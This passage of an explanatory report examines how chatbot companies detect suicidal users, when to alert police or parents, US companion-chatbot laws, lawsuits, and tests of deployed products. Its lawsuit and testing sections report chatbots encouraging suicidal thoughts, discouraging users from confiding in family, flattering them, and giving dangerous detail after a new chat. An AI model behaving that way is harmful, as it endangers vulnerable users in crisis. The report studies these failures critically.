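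OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company did not publish the countries involved, the number of arrests or a figure for any earlier quarter. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to including those details.

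In one of the two cases that OpenAI cites, police in Brazil arrested a 36-year-old farmer on suspicion of planning, over two months of conversations with ChatGPT, to kill his young son and attack police officers. OpenAI had sent information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that investigators received only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies. An officer who sees only the user's messages can't tell whether the user was answering a leading question or playing a part in a story. The same would be true of a report about suicide.

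It is reasonable to treat harm to others differently, because the potential victim has not consented to the risk. The number of cases is another obstacle to reporting self-harm to the police. OpenAI's 200 referrals amount to about 15 a week. If it called emergency services about 1% of the 1.35 million users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week, it would make 13,500 calls a week.

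### How 988 counsellors handle imminent risk

The 988 Lifeline has far more experience sending help to people who have not agreed to it. Its *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires counsellors to ask about suicide in every conversation. If the person has had suicidal thoughts in the past few days, the counsellor does a fuller safety assessment. If the person has done something to harm themselves that day, the counsellor checks whether an attempt is in progress.

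Someone is at imminent risk if the counsellor concludes that they want and intend to die, are able to act on it, and will probably seriously harm or kill themselves unless somebody intervenes. The counsellor then has to:

1. encourage the person to take part in securing their own safety;
2. work with them on the least invasive step that can achieve this;
3. call the emergency services without their consent only if they remain unwilling or unable to secure their own safety, or if an attempt is already in progress.

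A supervisor must be available at all hours and ideally approves each dispatch of emergency services beforehand. Supervisors review every dispatch afterwards, ideally within 72 hours. Centres must check that the emergency services reached the person, and must build formal links with a mobile crisis team where one exists.

Drapeau (2024), in *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal*, pooled reports from 988 centres covering almost two million calls in the financial years 2020 to 2023.

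| Outcome | Calls | Share of all calls | Compared with imminent-risk calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller at imminent risk | 66,209 | 3.4% | 100% |
| Emergency services sent with consent | 16,779 | 0.9% | 25.3% |
| Emergency services sent without consent | 16,402 | 0.8% | 24.8% |
| Emergency services sent, person not found | 5,578 | 0.3% | 8.4% |

Counsellors sent help without consent about once in every 120 calls, or roughly once for every four callers at imminent risk. The second figure is approximate because centres recorded dispatches separately from imminent-risk calls, and some defined the categories differently. Centres also chose whether to take part, so they may not be typical.

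The Lifeline's public help page tells callers that over half of emergency dispatches happen with consent. In these data, barely more than half (50.6%) of the dispatches that centres had classified happened with consent. The share falls to 43% of all dispatches if we include those in which responders could not find the person.

An earlier study by Gould and colleagues (2016) better shows what counsellors can achieve by talking. Drapeau reports that it examined 491 imminent-risk calls at eight centres. In 192 of them (39%), the counsellor judged that the risk fell enough during the call that no rescue was needed. Counsellors sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation in 24.6% of the calls. If they had acted on the first alarming sentence, as a reviewer with a transcript may have to, they would have sent help to many people who turned out not to need it.

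Counsellors can also do too little. Researchers who monitored calls to crisis centres in 2003 and 2004 found 33 suicide attempts in progress, and counsellors had sent emergency services in only six. This finding led to the Lifeline's first guidelines on imminent risk. But guidelines do not guarantee consistency. In figures from 2007, one centre sent emergency services on 0.5% of its calls and another on 8.5%. The centres may have had different callers, but a gap that wide probably also reflects different habits. Chatbot reviewers would presumably vary too, and a company can measure this by giving several of them the same conversations.

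Emergency responders cannot always find the person at risk. CBS News reports that 988 counsellors cannot see a caller's exact location and have to ask a 911 dispatcher to trace it, which happens only in rare situations. In Drapeau's 988 data, responders did not find the person in about one in seven dispatches. A chatbot company may know only a user's email address and approximate location, so responders would probably fail to find the user more often.

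### Facebook's suicide detection programme

Facebook has tried a system closer to what a chatbot company might use. *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (2017) announced software that searched posts and live videos for signs of suicidal thoughts. A trained employee reviewed each case and could show the user helpline numbers or suggest contacting a friend. If the danger seemed imminent, Facebook might contact the local authorities (Facebook, 2018).

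In one early month, the programme led to more than 100 "wellness checks", visits by emergency responders. It produced 3,500 reports in the year to November 2018, about ten a day, according to MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018). Facebook did not use the software in the European Union, where data protection law restricts the collection of health details.

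Advisory Board (2019) reported that Mark Zuckerberg described the 3,500 as people "who needed help", but the figure counts alerts. It doesn't show how many people responders found in danger or how many were better off afterwards. The *New York Times* examined four police reports and found that the programme did not always work as intended. *AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance* adds that it is unclear what the company does with the information after an alert.

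The lawyer Mason Marks raised a different danger in an article that New Atlas quotes. At the time, Singapore could imprison people for up to a year for attempting suicide, so a report from Facebook could have led to a prosecution. Singapore has since repealed that law, but attempted suicide remains a crime in some other countries. A company that operates worldwide needs a separate rule for each of these countries and should not report suicidal users to the police in any of them.

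Facebook is an imperfect precedent for chatbots because its users were mostly writing for other people, who could notice a worrying post and report it. Normally only the user sees a chatbot conversation, so the user has a stronger claim to privacy, but friends are also less likely to see warning signs.

### A threshold for acting

Whether a company should act on a flag depends on how likely it is that the crisis is real and on what happens if it is not. Let *p* be the probability of a real crisis, *B* the benefit of acting in a real case and *C* the cost of a false alarm. Acting gains *B* with probability *p* and loses *C* with probability 1 − *p*, so it is better than doing nothing if

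*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

Suppose that a visit by the emergency services does 100 units of good for someone in a real crisis, and an alert to a relative does 50. A mistaken alert does 10 units of harm by causing embarrassment and perhaps a quarrel. A mistaken visit might do 60 units of harm if it is calm and brief, or 300 if it ends in handcuffs, a hospital bill or the loss of a job. These values are only illustrative, but they let us test the rule on the earlier detection example, in which 11.9% of flags were real before human review and 72% after it.

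| Action | *B* | *C* | Threshold | Act before review (11.9%)? | Act after review (72%)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert to a relative | 50 | 10 | 16.7% | no | yes |
| Emergency visit, milder harm | 100 | 60 | 37.5% | no | yes |
| Emergency visit, severe harm | 100 | 300 | 75% | no | no |

The classifier's output alone does not justify any action in the table. After review, the alert is clearly worthwhile, but at 72%, the police visit is worthwhile only if the harm from a mistaken visit is below about 257. People who agree about the classifier's accuracy may therefore still disagree about sending the police, because they differ on how much a visit harms someone who didn't need one. Someone who has never had reason to fear the police may put that harm at 60, while someone who has may put it at 300.

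The rule also shows why human review is easier to defend. If a chat has an 11.9% chance of being a real case, reading it is justified when the harm of a needless reading is less than about 13.5% of the benefit of finding a real case. Many people would accept that trade-off if the reader is careful and keeps the contents confidential.

There are three reasons to be stricter about emergency visits than the table suggests:

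- **A real crisis is not always an immediate danger.** The 72% includes everyone in crisis, but a visit brings its full benefit only to those who might otherwise act very soon. If that were one in ten, the relevant probability would be 7.2%, far below even the lower threshold.
- **The reviewers may be worse than assumed.** With the less accurate reviewers from the earlier example, only 39% of the flags would be real. An alert would still be clearly justified, but a visit would barely pass the 37.5% threshold.
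- **Doing nothing is not the only alternative.** A visit brings 50 more units of benefit than an alert in a real case and costs 50 more in a false one, even in the milder version. It is therefore better than an alert only if the probability exceeds 50%. In the severe version, the figure is 85%.

These numbers can't be used to decide a particular case, since nobody can measure the benefits and harms precisely. But a company that sends alerts has chosen a threshold, even if it hasn't written it down. If the company published the values behind that threshold, outsiders could challenge them.

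### Capacity and soft paternalism

Whether the company has any right to overrule the user is a separate question from whether an alert would do more good than harm. The answer depends partly on the user's decision-making capacity. English law, for example, presumes that adults have capacity and does not treat an unwise choice as proof that they lack it.

Capacity is assessed separately for each decision, so someone in suicidal distress may be unable to weigh the decision to end their life but still able to decide that their father must not be told. A company with good reason to doubt the first decision still has to consider the second.

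In *Harm to Self* (1986), the American philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished two justifications for protecting people from themselves. Hard paternalism, which he rejected, overrides a free and informed choice because it is bad for the person. Soft paternalism, which he accepted, permits interference only if the choice is not really voluntary, for instance because the person is confused, misinformed or severely disturbed, or if others need a short time to find out whether it is voluntary. On the soft view, a friend may stop a drunk man from signing a contract tonight, but not from signing it tomorrow when he is sober.

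Soft paternalism fits a suicidal crisis well in some respects, because intense suicidal feelings often subside within hours and most people in this state are ambivalent. 988 Lifeline (2024) also cites ambivalence and the effects of distress as reasons for acting without consent. It adds that a person who chooses to contact a suicide prevention service already appears ambivalent. But this last argument does not apply to chatbots. Someone who asks ChatGPT for help with a letter and then mentions suicide has not contacted a suicide prevention service, and may have chosen a chatbot because it was not one.

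Soft paternalism can also turn into hard paternalism without anyone noticing. If a company treats every wish to die as proof of a disturbed mind, no user could ever count as choosing freely, and the two kinds would no longer differ in practice. The company needs other evidence, such as a delusion, several nights without sleep, a sudden change since the morning, or a plea for help alongside the refusal. Soft paternalism is harder to apply to people who have had suicidal thoughts for many years, because a long-standing wish looks more like a settled one. Even then, sharp changes in those thoughts within a day are a reason to delay an irreversible act, though not to control the person for weeks.

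This argument justifies only the least intrusive step that will work. Briefly interrupting someone to find out what they want needs much less justification than forcing them to stay in hospital. A helpline banner is gentle, but showing it again to a user who has ignored it three times is no longer a serious attempt to help.

A company could follow the same order as 988. A trained person would first write to the user and ask about the danger, then offer to involve someone the user accepts. They would consider acting without consent only if that failed and the danger was immediate. Reviewers currently go straight from reading messages to alerting others. This is a weakness because it skips the kind of conversation that made rescue unnecessary for two in five callers at imminent risk.

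Parental alerts have a different justification, because parents already have authority over their child and a duty to protect them. But that authority is much weaker for a 17-year-old than for a 13-year-old, and ChatGPT's published alert policy does not distinguish between the two ages.

### Harm from police visits

*AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance* quotes the ethicists Joshua Skorburg and Phoebe Friesen, who argue that police visits can do more harm than good. Between 2015 and August 2020, American police killed 1,362 people who were experiencing mental health problems, 23% of everyone they killed in that period. Critics point out that the danger is greater for Black and Indigenous people.

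The figure covers every kind of encounter, including arrests, so it does not show how dangerous a welfare check is. For that, we would need to know how many checks the police made and how many ended in a death. Trans Lifeline's *Safe Hotlines for Crisis Callers* claims that dozens of unwanted interventions turn fatal every year, but it is a campaign page and its claim has the same limitation. Still, the 988 Lifeline accepts that contact with emergency services can be traumatic and dangerous for some people. Even an uncommon harm matters when most of those affected were never in danger.

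Sending a mobile crisis team instead of the police would address much of this objection, but many places have no such team. Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) calls for ending all intervention without consent. That would prevent these harms, but it would also leave a person alone during an attempt that they might regret minutes later. About a quarter of the people in the 33 monitored attempts changed their minds during the call. A better compromise is to reserve emergency visits for an attempt in progress or a danger that a counsellor has confirmed by talking to the person, and to tell the responders that the call is about a person's health, not a crime.

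### Unsafe homes

Telling the family can make things worse if the family is the cause of the distress, as a commentary in Fortune (2017) warned about Facebook's programme. A teenager may be suicidal because a parent hits them, or may have told only the chatbot that they are gay. Even an alert that gives no details can lead a controlling parent to demand to see the phone.

Reviewers should therefore look for danger to the user and for any sign that the parent is part of it. If they find such signs, they should withhold the usual alert and refer the case to a child protection specialist. A transcript won't always contain these signs, so teenagers also need a second contact they can choose themselves, such as an aunt or a school counsellor. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was exploring an emergency contact for teenagers, under parental oversight. But Trusted Contact launched in 2026 for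 adults only. Parental oversight would also make such a contact much less useful to the teenagers who most need somebody other than a parent.

The objection is weaker for most families, because parents usually want to help and often do not know that anything is wrong. Sophie Rottenberg's parents did not know. Abandoning alerts because some homes are dangerous would leave many other teenagers without the person most likely to help them.

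### Privacy and users who stop confiding

Reporting a crisis creates records that can outlast it. Reviewers see private messages, a relative learns a secret, and the police may keep a file. OpenAI limits what its reviewers can access and shares only what a parent or responder needs. These limits are sensible, but they do not help a user who expected no human to read the conversation. The company should explain the rules in a sentence or two when a person first confides something serious, and remind the person before a reviewer reads the messages.

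Fear of being reported may also keep people from writing openly. In a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults, which Drapeau cites, 41% were concerned that 988 would send the police if they used it, and 40% were concerned that they would have to go to hospital. Fear of the police was also one of the most common reasons Koko users gave for not contacting a crisis service. Critics such as Jess Stohlmann-Rainey, a former crisis line director, think such fears are justified. Stohlmann-Rainey told Mad in America that the Lifeline's revised policy had dropped the term "active rescue" but changed little in practice.

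People who state these fears may still use the service. The poll also covered the general public's views of a telephone line, not chatbot users' views of alerts. But the fear is much more common than the event. Counsellors send help without consent on fewer than 1% of calls, so accurate information might reassure many people. A chatbot company could offer that reassurance only if it published how often it alerts others and kept the number low.

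Alerting other people could do more harm than good if it deters even a small share of users from confiding. In the earlier example with a million users, 1,283 people in crisis and 499 who were not were still flagged after human review. Sending help to all of them would produce a net benefit of about 98,000 units, using the milder harm of 60 units for each person not in crisis. Suppose each user who stops confiding loses 20 units' worth of support and safer replies. About 4,900 such users, or 0.5% of the million, would cancel the whole benefit, and most of them would never have received a visit.

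No published study seems to have measured whether alerts make users more guarded about suicidal thoughts. A company could find out by introducing alerts in some regions before others and comparing how many users write openly about such thoughts. A drop after the alerts were announced would suggest that people had become more guarded, particularly if surveys found no matching drop in distress. The comparison should include people who switch to another chatbot, because they would disappear from the company's data and their absence might be mistaken for a success.

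## What the law requires and what tests of deployed products find

By September 2026, twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots. All require companies to detect suicidal statements and refer the user to a crisis service, but most guarantee adults little more than that. Newer laws for minors also restrict how the chatbot behaves. In one large test of real products, two popular companion apps rarely made even that referral.

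### The first laws, in California and New York

New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's SB 243 in January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect this definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots because it depends on what a product can do, not on how a company markets it.

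Under SB 243, a company may offer a companion chatbot only if it has a protocol to stop the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a notice that refers users to a hotline or text line if they express suicidal thoughts, and the company must publish details of the protocol. If a reasonable person might take the chatbot for a human, the company must disclose that it is artificial. The company must always disclose this to users it knows are minors, and must remind them at least every three hours to take a break.

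New York's shorter law requires "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm, followed by a referral, according to the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025). The New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) also requires that every user see a notice that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. Few people are likely to see the repeated notices, since even the heaviest user in the trial by OpenAI and MIT averaged less than half an hour a day.

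The two states also enforce their laws differently. In California, anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $15,000 for each day of a violation, and the money goes to a suicide prevention fund (New York State Senate, *Enforcement*, 2025).

From July 2027, companies in California must report each year how many crisis referral notices they issued, and the state will publish the figures. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, an earlier draft would also have required companies to count how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject, and to submit to independent audits. The count of times the chatbot raised suicide is the biggest loss, because it was the only one that measured the chatbot's own behaviour.

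It isn't clear that either law would have changed much for Sophie Rottenberg, because ChatGPT had already suggested 988 and a therapist to her, which is roughly the referral both laws now require.

### Stricter rules for minors

In September 2026, California passed a second law, SB 1119, or "Adam's Law", named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Most of its duties begin in July 2027. The law requires companies either to determine each user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for children (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026).

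If a company determines that a child is at credible and imminent risk of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's (unless this would put the child at risk of serious harm), give the child a direct connection to 988 or a similar helpline, or do both. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reported that companies will have to alert parents, but the text of the law lets them offer the helpline connection instead, which leaves the child to decide whether to use it.

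Both options apply only after the company has determined that the threat exists. A company with a poor detector will determine this less often and so face this duty less often, although a court might still find its crisis protocol inadequate.

Other parts of the law apply without the child having to do anything. By default, the chatbot must not carry memories from one conversation to the next or send push notifications, and only a parent can change these settings. The memory rule has an exception for information needed to keep the child safe, so a company could still keep safety notes like OpenAI's. The chatbot also must not simulate romantic interest, flatter the child excessively, encourage the child to rely on it for emotional support, or discourage the child from confiding in an adult.

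The law also limits children to one hour per session and two hours per day unless a parent changes this. It states no exception for a crisis, so a teenager who mentions suicide after 58 minutes could lose the chat two minutes later. Companies will need to find out whether they may keep a restricted crisis mode open past the limit, and regulators should say clearly that they may.

By 2028, companies must test whether children and parents can find and use the safety features. The requirement is useful, but the children will presumably be calm during the test, so the features may look easier to use than they are in a crisis.

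Adam's Law also appears to leave a gap in California law. It deletes SB 243's rules for minors from January 2027, but most of the replacements start six months later.

New York passed its own, stricter law on 28 October 2026. From January 2027, it will ban a dozen "unsafe" chatbot features for users under 18, including pretending to be human and encouraging self-harm (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). A summary of the bill by the law firm Fox Rothschild also lists flattery and emotional appeals. Violations can cost up to $25,000, and the state will set up a website for complaints (Xinhua, 2026, *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots*).

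### Other states and countries

*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the twelve state laws in force or due to take effect by the end of 2027. Three of them, in Colorado, Georgia and Oregon, require a further step if a user's crisis is severe or continues. Oregon's law, the most specific, requires the chatbot to provide "additional intervention" based on clinical best practice if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources. This addresses a common failure, since many of the chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested stopped suggesting outside help after one refusal.

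States also differ on how often a chatbot must remind users that it is not human. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that Connecticut and Washington require a reminder every three hours for adults and every hour for minors, while Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon require one only for minors, every three hours. These intervals bear little relation to how long a suicidal crisis lasts. Oregon and Washington also let individuals sue companies directly, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

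Congress was still considering several chatbot proposals in September 2026. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots and children in 2025, but an inquiry does not create new duties.

China's internet regulator proposed a much stronger duty in draft rules published in December 2025. If a user expressed an intention to kill or harm themselves, a person would have to take over the conversation and the company would have to contact a guardian or emergency contact. This rule would hardly depend on the user's judgment, but most flags are false when crises are rare, so a large service would need thousands of staff and would often contact families by mistake. The European Union's AI Act bans systems that manipulate people, or exploit their age or disability, in ways likely to cause significant harm, but it does not require chatbots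 to have a crisis protocol.

### How much the laws leave to the user

| Duty | Where it applies | What the user still has to do | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer the user to a crisis service | all twelve states | accept help and make contact | user-dependent |
| Disclose that the chatbot is not human | all twelve states, with different triggers | read the notice and act on it | user-dependent |
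| Remind the user to take a break | California, for minors | notice a problem and stop | user-dependent |
| Connect a child directly to a helpline | Adam's Law, as one of two options | want help and use the connection | user-dependent |
| Alert a linked parent | Adam's Law, as the other option | nothing in the crisis, if the accounts are linked | advance |
| Intervene further if a crisis continues | Colorado, Georgia, Oregon | depends on the company's procedure | either |
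| Prevent suicidal content in replies | California | nothing | system-side |
| Limit time, memory and notifications | Adam's Law, for minors | nothing | system-side |
| Avoid flattery and emotional manipulation | Adam's Law and New York's 2026 law, for minors | nothing | system-side |

The claim that chatbot laws mostly require referrals and reminders is therefore largely right for adults. Companies must detect a crisis without the user's help, but the response every state requires still depends on the user. California's rule on suicidal content is an important exception.

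For minors, the claim is becoming outdated. Ten of the twelve laws that Tobey and colleagues compared had extra rules for them, and New York has since added its own. These rules mostly control the chatbot's behaviour and need nothing from the child. But judgment in a crisis does not become reliable at 18, and Rottenberg was 29. Legislators have good reasons to restrict adults less, such as privacy and free choice. Those reasons do not apply to banning chatbots from discouraging someone from confiding in another person, because such a ban would take nothing away from adults.

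### Lawsuits over chatbot design

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in California in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts, gave him harmful information and discouraged him from telling his family. According to their complaint, OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but the company did not intervene. The parents asked the court to require OpenAI to alert emergency contacts and automatically end conversations about methods of self-harm, among other measures.

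OpenAI denies responsibility for the death. In its November 2025 court response, it argued that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had evaded its safeguards and broken its terms of use. Both numbers come from the parties' filings, not from a judge or jury. Both could be correct, in which case detection and referral each worked many times, but the decision to tell someone was still left to a suicidal 16-year-old.

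In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, filed in Florida in October 2024, Megan Garcia alleged that the design of Character.AI contributed to the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She claimed the company's chatbot presented itself as a real person and a romantic partner and lacked adequate protections for children. Character.AI expressed sympathy, pointed to new safety features and argued that the US Constitution protected the chatbot's output as speech. Google, which Garcia also sued, said it had not designed or managed the app.

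In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of the claims to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case never established whether the design caused the death. The ruling showed that a court may treat a chatbot as a product whose maker can be liable for defects, a theory that also covers adults.

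Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Levy reports that they accuse it of breaking consumer protection laws by harming children and deceiving adults. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* reports that the complaints allege ChatGPT encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide, while the company presented it as safe. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states. If the states win on deception, companies will have a strong reason to check their public statements about safeguards against their own data.

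### Tests of products as people use them

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, an October 2026 paper by researchers at a Singapore government agency and the non-profit FAR.AI, tested the public versions of six products, including any safety layers the companies had added. It tested one of them, Character.AI, as three characters: a best friend, a therapist and a bully.

A language model played six people, from a teenage girl to an elderly widow. Each person had suicidal thoughts without a plan in some conversations and an explicit plan in others. The researchers kept 960 conversations of 20 turns each, and another model, GPT-5.4, checked every reply for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as agreeing with harmful beliefs or taking the place of professional care.

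| Product | Conversations with at least five instances of harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, bully | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, best friend | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The Character.AI therapist, which a user in distress might well choose, did worst. Grok recognised the risk in 85% of its conversations but behaved harmfully in nearly as many, so detection alone did not protect the user. Crisis referrals, the one response that every state law requires, had 5.4% coverage in the companion apps and 82.9% in the general-purpose chatbots.

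Products also differed in how they reacted once the user had a plan. The share of GPT-5.5 conversations with at least five instances of harm fell from 23.3% to 10.0%, while Grok's rose from 65% to 100%. Replika's average number of harmful behaviours rose from 6 to 18. Companion apps behaved no more safely when they recognised that the user was in crisis.

The differences between products are too large to dismiss, but the exact percentages are uncertain. Six experts approved the definitions of harmful behaviour but did not check how the judge, GPT-5.4, applied them. GPT-5.4 also comes from the same company as GPT-5.5, one of the safest products in the test. The invented users were Singaporean, so the results do not show that any company broke American law. The researchers write that no mandatory safety standards exist for companion chatbots. That claim overlooks the state laws, although none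 of them appears to set a minimum accuracy for detection.

Wojciech Pichowicz and colleagues (2025, *Scientific Reports*) sent increasingly serious suicidal messages to 29 chatbots, many of them mental health apps. None met the researchers' original standard for an adequate response. Fifteen met a looser standard, and the other 14 did not, often because they gave no emergency contact details.

In a 2026 *Nature Medicine* study, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, with written patient cases. The product's crisis banner appeared in only 4 of 14 cases that involved suicidal thoughts. It was more likely to appear when the patient had not described a specific method, the reverse of what a clinician would want. Fourteen cases are too few to estimate a precise rate, but enough to show that a company cannot assume its banner will appear.

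Human testers can find failures that scripted tests miss. Common Sense Media used teen test accounts to examine Claude with models from the 4.5 and 4.6 generations. After testers disclosed suicidal thoughts, Claude responded cautiously and refused a dangerous request. But when they opened a new chat and asked again, it often answered in detail. Testers could also delete sensitive information from the profile that Claude kept about them, so these safeguards depended on the user choosing not to reset them.

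### What simulated users cannot show

Tests with simulated users can show whether a chatbot gives a harmful reply or leaves out a helpline number, but not whether a person would have read the number, called it or felt worse. A good score therefore shows only that the chatbot gave the replies the researchers wanted.

Simulated users also behave unrealistically. They keep writing for 20 turns, while a real person may feel ashamed and close the app after two. They have no parent in the next room and no years of earlier conversations. A model that plays a suicidal person may also express distress more clearly than people do, which would make detection look easier than it is.

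Such tests also cannot show how common a failure is. Researchers choose the situations, so a failure in 85% of test conversations might occur in only a tiny share of real ones. Real conversations, such as those in the audit of the mental health chatbot Ash, can provide some evidence of this if users agree to share them, but the people who agree may differ from those who keep their distress private.

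### Figures that companies should publish

The number of referral notices, which California will collect, is a poor measure of safety. Suppose two services each issue 100,000 notices in a year, at most one per user. The first has 60,000 users in crisis and sends notices to 54,000 of them and to 46,000 other users. The second has 200,000 users in crisis and sends notices to 60,000 of them and to 40,000 other users. Both report the same number, but the first misses 6,000 users in crisis and the second misses 140,000.

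Outsiders would need at least five figures to judge a safeguard:

| Figure | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Missed cases | clinicians read a random sample of conversations that the software did not flag |
| False alarms | clinicians read a random sample of those it did flag |
| Time to review | the time from the worrying message to a human decision and any alert, including the slowest tenth of cases |
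| Referrals completed | the number of people who reached a counsellor, not the number who clicked |
| Outcomes | surveys of distress and safety hours and weeks later, with the user's consent |

Missed cases are the hardest to measure because they are rare. If clinicians read *n* random unflagged conversations and find no crisis, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of missed cases is below about 3/*n*. To show that it is below 0.01%, they would have to read 30,000 conversations, which would take 2,500 hours at five minutes each. Even then, if 0.15% of all conversations involved a crisis, the detector could be missing one crisis in 15. A large company can afford this, but it should use conversations from users who have agreed to such research.

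Measuring referrals and outcomes requires help from outside the company. A helpline can ask callers whether a chatbot referred them and publish only totals, so that no company learns who called. Independent researchers could follow up with users who consent. Suicide deaths are too rare, and depend on too many other things, to be a useful yearly measure of a single product.

Companies should publish these figures together, because it is easy to improve any one of them by making another worse. For example, a detector can avoid missing anyone by flagging everyone, and reviewers can work faster by dismissing every case. Adam's Law will require large companies to have independent audits from 2029, and the auditors must describe how the company tested its safeguards. But the public will see only a high-level summary, and the law does not require that summary to include any of the five figures.
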